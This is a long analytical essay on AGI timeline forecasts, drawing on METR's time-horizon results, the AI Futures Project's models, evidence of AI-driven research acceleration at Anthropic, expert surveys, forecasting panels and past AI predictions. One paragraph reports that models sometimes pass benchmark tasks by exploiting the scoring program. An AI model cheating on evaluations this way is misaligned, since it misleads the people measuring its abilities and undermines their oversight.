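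In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to its choices of analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size matters little to a forecast, because at a doubling time of four months it moves the extrapolated date by less than six weeks. A tenfold error would move it by only 13 months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it, but finds that this changes the forecast date by no more than about a year.

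Cheating is harder to correct for. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it, and METR has to decide whether to count these passes. Suppose a model passes 60% of 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of its passes are cheats. With *k* at 1, its horizon is 24 hours if METR counts the cheats as successes and about 15 hours if it counts them as failures. METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not consider the resulting figures robust.

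### Tidy tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title is a fair summary of the results, for which METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

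This pattern makes sense if reinforcement learning is responsible for much of the recent growth. A computer can quickly check whether code passes its tests, but it takes months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can score, so they mainly measure AI on the kinds of tasks where this training works best.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their research to estimate the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

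Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the speed of a generally skilled programmer. Naam reports that a specialist in the exact field might be up to ten times as fast, but even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap. If the gap were constant, it would only delay the forecast. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap would add about 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is a much more serious problem for the extrapolation.

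The published figures allow a rough check of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these two ranges gives the following time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
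|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The curve became flatter because agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. Two ranges are thin evidence for a whole curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside them. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, which could hide some of the progress. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam can be right about reliability even if METR's trend at 50% carries over to real work. Someone forecasting when AI will replace researchers needs to know whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more, which depends largely on how easily people can catch the AI's mistakes.

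### How the AI Futures Project gets from a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when there will be an automated coder, AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. A forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need and estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes. Together, these give the effective compute required. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, including the help that AI gives to AI research. The forecast can therefore change if spending slows or research speeds up, unlike a forecast that only extends the past trend in horizons.

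Forecasts depend heavily on whether the time horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while under superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. On that curve, the horizon grows from 16 hours to a working year in about 21 months, compared with 28 months if every doubling takes four months. Three years after the 16-hour mark, it would be far longer than any task that people do.

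One argument for such a curve is that an AI that could do any human task, however long, would have no finite time horizon. But the essay *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the existing measurements fit several curves. A forecaster who chooses one is relying on an argument about how abilities develop, which the data can neither confirm nor rule out.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely accept this, writing in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and they acknowledged that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different dates. They kept the model but added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

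Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles. In an invented example, AI now makes engineers twice as fast, an automated coder would make them 17 times as fast, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or 20 months. Uplift is a more direct measure of progress toward an automated coder than the horizon is, but companies mostly learn their uplift by asking staff, who may not know it.

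The other method uses revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay for what AI can do. A forecaster has to decide how much a company with an automated coder would earn, and the growth rate is again uncertain. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Another tenfold increase would take two years at the 2024 rate but just over one at the early 2026 rate. Much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was becoming a larger share of the total.

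### Why the medians moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later during 2025. His group says this was mainly because a new model assumed less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had also run at only about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, though they later raised this estimate to about 75%.

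In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier and gave four reasons. METR had revised its tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one.

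The two changes to his inputs explain much of the shift in his forecast. A working year is about nine doublings from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, so shortening each doubling by six weeks brings the forecast forward by more than 13 months. Cutting the threshold from three years to one removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He changed the doubling time in response to measurements, but he lowered the threshold because one model seemed impressive. That may well have been reasonable, but it shows how much a forecast that looks like an extrapolation can still depend on judgment.

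The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. This milestone, which comes after the automated coder, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months later, the group's forecasts changed much more because of evidence about how much AI was already speeding up AI research.

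### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which implies doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. These agree well with other recent estimates, but they aren't independent support because the rule comes from METR's own measurements.

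METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and used the company's version of the index, which includes unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research substantially. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

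Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. To do that, AI would have had to make each researcher more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers do not directly increase.

The result depends heavily on how METR calculated it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A speed-up measured at Anthropic alone could partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals, which would not continue once it was ahead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually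 slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Any claim that progress has doubled faces a more basic difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Ten points at the top of the index may represent a larger or smaller improvement than ten points lower down. The index will show a false acceleration if points become easier to gain as models improve, and hide a real one if they become harder to gain. METR's comparison of two periods cannot rule out either distortion, because the later models also score higher.

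Outsiders can do little to check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave funders relying on METR's judgment, and METR relies on Anthropic for access. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

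### What researchers report about their own work

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps, and the answers vary enormously. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's surveys in May for their sample size, their wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

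OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the estimate of 12 times. The two estimates come from different companies and different questions, but asking about a trade-off probably gives a better estimate because it makes people think about what they would lose.

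The amount of code written is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer Anthropic's research speed-up from its reported figures, using assumptions he said some of his colleagues rejected. One reader replied that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double output. A much larger rise in code would then mean researchers had changed how they work, perhaps by testing more ideas that are no better than before.

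Success rates by type of work better indicate what remains for people to do. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running and serving models. The company's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind its latest models. They still considered themselves better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, though one doubted that this would last.

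### The forecasts of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They used several methods to produce the new dates.

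| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
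| The August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from the same company and several start from METR's estimate. If the 1.7 figure is too high, their forecasts will all tend to be too early.

The February 2027 date depends on a particularly doubtful assumption about research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. In the median run that fits METR's estimate, AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations AI designed were useful, or with OpenAI researchers' view that they still choose ideas better than AI does. METR's November tests covered public models, and Anthropic's unreleased ones may be better. Even so, the direct evidence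 on taste favors the later dates in the table.

How the speed-up grows from here matters more than its current size. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, their forecast dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most runs that reached 1.7. The part of the speed-up due to AI rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and both exponential and linear growth fit these two points equally well. If that part keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, progress will be nearly ten times as fast as the old rate by November 2027. If it adds 0.5 every six months instead, progress will be 2.7 times as fast.

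On the faster path, AI progress sustains itself, as it does in Davidson's model when the returns to research are high enough. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. To the extent that Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration would slow when spending does.

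Reactions to the report vary even among people who take the risk seriously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that anyone who had followed the companies' own statements should have changed their forecast months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Forecasters outside the companies may therefore learn of a change in the trend only some time after it begins.

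## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who have worked on the question for years, so a funder may also want to know what the rest of the field expects. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now collects monthly forecasts from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The best-known median dates for human-level AI from these surveys and the panel are in the 2040s or around 2050, at least 15 years later than the AI Futures Project's.

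### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks each researcher for only three points on a curve showing the chance that AI will have reached a milestone by a given time. Half of the respondents estimate the chance within set periods, for example 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing). The other half estimate how long it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing).

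To combine the answers, analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They have used the Gamma distribution, which has only two parameters, so it can match two of the points exactly but often misses the third. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Switching to curves that pass through all three points barely changed the combined forecast.

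The analysts then average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the survey's 50% date is the year when that average reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the survey would report an even chance by 2040, although two of the three think it unlikely.

Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability for each year, which is 30% in this example, but had very little confidence that this was better. The choice matters most for the early tail. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-years group gave an average chance of 18% that AI would be able to do every task within ten years, but the median was 10%, because a minority with very short timelines raised the average.

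Averaging dates instead of probabilities does not work, because nothing limits how late a date can be. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

### The main surveys since 2016

The poll of the most-cited AI scientists that Muehlhauser relied on in 2015 was part of a larger study, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which also surveyed several other groups. Across all the groups, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by some point between about 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Among the most-cited scientists, whom the study calls the TOP100 group, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

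AI Impacts uses the same term as Müller and Bostrom, who asked only about most professions, but it asks about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because this target is harder, the 2061 date from its first survey does not show that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

| Collected | Respondents | Even chance that AI can do every task | Years away | Even chance that AI can do every occupation |
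|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Much later than 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the dates by which respondents in each of the four surveys saw a 50% chance of AI performing the tasks they were asked about. Those dates moved two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 17 years earlier by the end of 2024. This reversed the drift towards later dates that Muehlhauser had found in older forecasts.

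Some of the drop in the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), may be due to a change in who took part. That year AI Impacts began inviting researchers who had published at any of six leading venues, up from two. It used the same six in 2024, so the further drop of five years is harder to explain that way.

The 2042 date was already old when AI Impacts published it. Respondents answered before METR introduced its time horizon metric, and before nearly all the progress on it that now leads forecasters to expect AGI soon.

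### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly split survey respondents into two groups to ask how soon AI would do every task. One group was given probabilities and asked for the number of years, and its median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The other group was given numbers of years and asked for probabilities. Its median answer was 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Because the groups were assigned at random, the 20-year difference comes from how the question was framed.

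Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. But the combined dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the occupations date is based on 774 answers. The fixed-years group gave a median chance of 30% that machines could do all tasks within 20 years, and 2% that they could do all occupations.

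TheZvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected AI to be better than people at everything and then make little difference for several generations. AI Impacts told respondents to consider only what was feasible, so slow adoption would not explain the gap between the two dates. More likely, many people answered each question without considering what it implied for the other.

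The questions differed in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. AI Impacts still cannot fully explain the gap, which narrowed from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

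Adamczewski treated the questions about tasks and occupations as versions of one question and combined the 2023 answers. His preferred method gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He wanted to stop readers from choosing whichever date suited them. He found seven academic papers that cited either date, and six of them gave only the date for tasks. AI Impacts had acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that leaving out the occupation answers biased its 2059 date.

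The combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers, so it may not be close to what many respondents believe. The spread of opinion is more informative. The middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%, though some of that range comes from the wording, since Adamczewski combined answers to different questions.

Changes between surveys are better evidence of what researchers expect than the dates are. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so the wording should affect each survey similarly. Since 2022, the date for tasks has moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier. Researchers clearly expect faster progress than they did in 2022, though neither date reliably shows when they expect AI to reach these milestones.

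### Who replies, and how they decide

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that this rate is normal or even high for a survey of this size, and notes that a similar study by other researchers got 4%.

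A low response rate makes the results misleading only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. To reduce that risk, AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague about the topic. In 2023, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and those who replied expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall forecast earlier.

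The AI Impacts survey probably misses many of the people closest to the leading models, because it finds researchers through their publications and frontier AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues it uses. This may make the survey's forecast dates later than they would otherwise be. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

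There is an opposite bias in who becomes an AI researcher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say whether correcting for both would make the combined date earlier or later.

Most respondents also have no model of AI progress to draw on. A researcher can be an expert in training image classifiers without having a view on when machines will be able to do every job. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and in 2023 only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

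Grace replies that policymakers bet on guesses about the future whether or not they admit it. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also cautions that survey answers are rough estimates, and that people should often analyse the question more carefully instead of acting on the exact numbers. For a foundation that has already paid for that analysis, the surveys are mainly useful for checking how unusual its own forecasters are.

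### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel made the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person.

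The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the possibility that the panel never agrees this century. To include it for someone who gave all the median expert's answers, multiply by 80%:

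P(agreed by *T*) = 0.8 × P(agreed by *T*, if agreed before 2100)

The chance is then 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, in about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A reader who mistook 2050 for an unconditional median would therefore place this forecaster's median about seven years too early. After the same correction, the superforecasters' probability is 40% by 2047.

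The panel was also forecasting its own members' opinions, and FRI had already misreported the results of another question of this kind. In 2025, FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that FRI reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as the chance that this scenario would happen. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario may still think there is no chance of it happening. FRI later corrected its wording, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

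The AGI question avoids that error because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree that AGI exists. But that agreement could come years after the system is built if people dispute whether it qualifies. FRI's summary also gives two different thresholds, the 90th percentile of human performance in the main text and better than top human performance in a footnote.

Another question was closer to Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. Panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, and superforecasters about 32%. These figures are much higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, partly because a minority of high answers can raise an average, and partly because AI could transform the economy without outperforming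 professionals in every office job. A funder who looked only at the 2050 date would miss that the same panel sees a substantial chance of enormous change by 2040.

The panel does not seem to expect the recent trend in time horizons to continue. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster's date was 2028. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. If that doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than ten months, by early 2027. Panelists who answered 2030 must have either expected progress to slow sharply or not done this calculation.

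### Metaculus and its fixed tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive, and uses fixed tests to decide whether it has. The easier question requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), do well on language and school mathematics tests, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

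Exact tests reduce arguments about whether the event has happened, but they make its forecast date harder to compare with a survey's. A system could pass every test in Metaculus's harder question and still be unable to do many jobs, so the forecast date could be too early for AGI as FRI defines it. The date could also be too late if AI outperformed people at all office work before a robot could build the car.

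Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, which may make the site's dates earlier. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* says that many of them belong to online communities where belief in near-term AGI is strong. The contributor reports a Metaculus median of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, about ten years before AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones.

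### What remains when the definitions match

Opinion has moved since FRI collected its forecasts. Mother Jones reports that people who worry about AI takeover used to expect the most extreme danger in perhaps a decade and now expect it within the next few years. It also stresses that this community is small and that many people dispute its premises.

A poll of other researchers also suggests short timelines, though it is much weaker evidence than the AI Impacts surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in early October. Of these, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. But 52% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% therefore gave both kinds of answer, so they either expected the breakthrough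 within five years or answered inconsistently.

| Group | Event | Condition | Collected | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None stated | December 2024 | 2098 |
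| Experts, FRI | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, FRI | Same as above | Happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, Cybernews | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | None stated | October 2026 | About 2029 (middle answer) |
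| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | Nobody deliberately slows AI down | November 2026 | About the end of 2027 (35% to 65% before 2028) |

FRI's experts gave a date eight years later than AI Impacts' respondents did, even before including the chance that the event never happens. Different definitions do not explain this gap, because FRI's event is easier in two important ways: it excludes physical work and lets AI cost five times as much as a person. Nor does timing, since FRI's experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. The two groups must have different views of AI progress, or the way FRI asked the question must have made a large difference.

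Of the forecasts in the table, those by FRI's experts and the AI Futures Project cover the most similar milestones, since both predict when AI could do essentially all office work, but their dates are about 22 years apart. New evidence explains only a little of this gap, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already December 2030 in January 2026, before FRI's panel answered. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody slows AI down, but that could explain the rest only if FRI's experts thought a slowdown of many years was very likely. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how quickly AI will improve, and a funder cannot remove it by choosing a better definition.

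## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

A funder comparing two groups whose dates are 22 years apart can't check which has been more accurate about AGI itself, because neither has a record. A forecast of AGI by 2050 can't be tested until AGI arrives or 2050 passes, and a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance can claim to have been reasonable either way.

Researchers score people on nearer events, such as benchmark results, and then have to argue that skill at predicting those carries over to more distant ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback and the lack of good proxies as reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such distant questions. Even nearer events can take years to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus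 forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, and that 42 of them were still open in June 2023.

Enough time has passed to check forecasts from decades ago, but they are still hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that many were too vague to judge, and that the information needed to check even the precise ones could be difficult to find.

### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

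In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the first AI researchers seemed to think that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions to test the common argument that AI researchers have always promised too much, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

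| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | I. J. Good, mathematician | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | Machines technically able to do any work a man can do | By 1980 | 20 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that can design better machines, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 |
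| 1970 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Computers with adult human intelligence | Middle answer between 1992 and 2022 | 20 to 50 |

Some of the most quoted predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Simon went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and his denial is believable because the article got several basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

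Good's forecasts are harder to excuse, because he gave dates and ranges and was wrong each time. His expected date moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, and his ranges were far too narrow. In 1977 John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, gave a range of 5 to 500 years, which is too wide to be useful for planning but has not been proved wrong.

In the 1972 survey, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published the next year, only 27% of respondents expected human-level computers within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The 50 years ended in 2022, so well over half of the respondents appear to have guessed too early. The field as a whole was therefore too optimistic, though much less so than the famous optimists' quotations suggest. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so we cannot tell whether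 those who were wrong had allowed for a delay.

Published predictions probably also make early AI researchers look more optimistic than they were. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers did not discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about the timing.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few still discussed human-level AI as a near-term prospect. Investment boomed again in the early 1980s, but mainly in expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Senior researchers warned at a 1984 panel that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". A search for individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992 found only three, all based on extrapolations of computing power. The record therefore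 contains one major case of overoptimism about human-level AI, and the later boom and bust is weak evidence of how well researchers forecast it.

At least one critic of the time did much better. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, in a report for the RAND Corporation, that the AI methods of the day could not lead to general intelligence. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses his critique as one of its five cases. AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus at the time. Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He thought he would probably have found Dreyfus persuasive in 1965, but admitted that he might not have read the report, or might have deferred to the experts who dismissed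 it. A foundation that pays for criticism of its timelines has the same difficulty in telling which critic is right before the outcome is known.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

The saying that AI is always 20 years away has some support. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. If that were true, a funder would have little reason to consult experts about dates.

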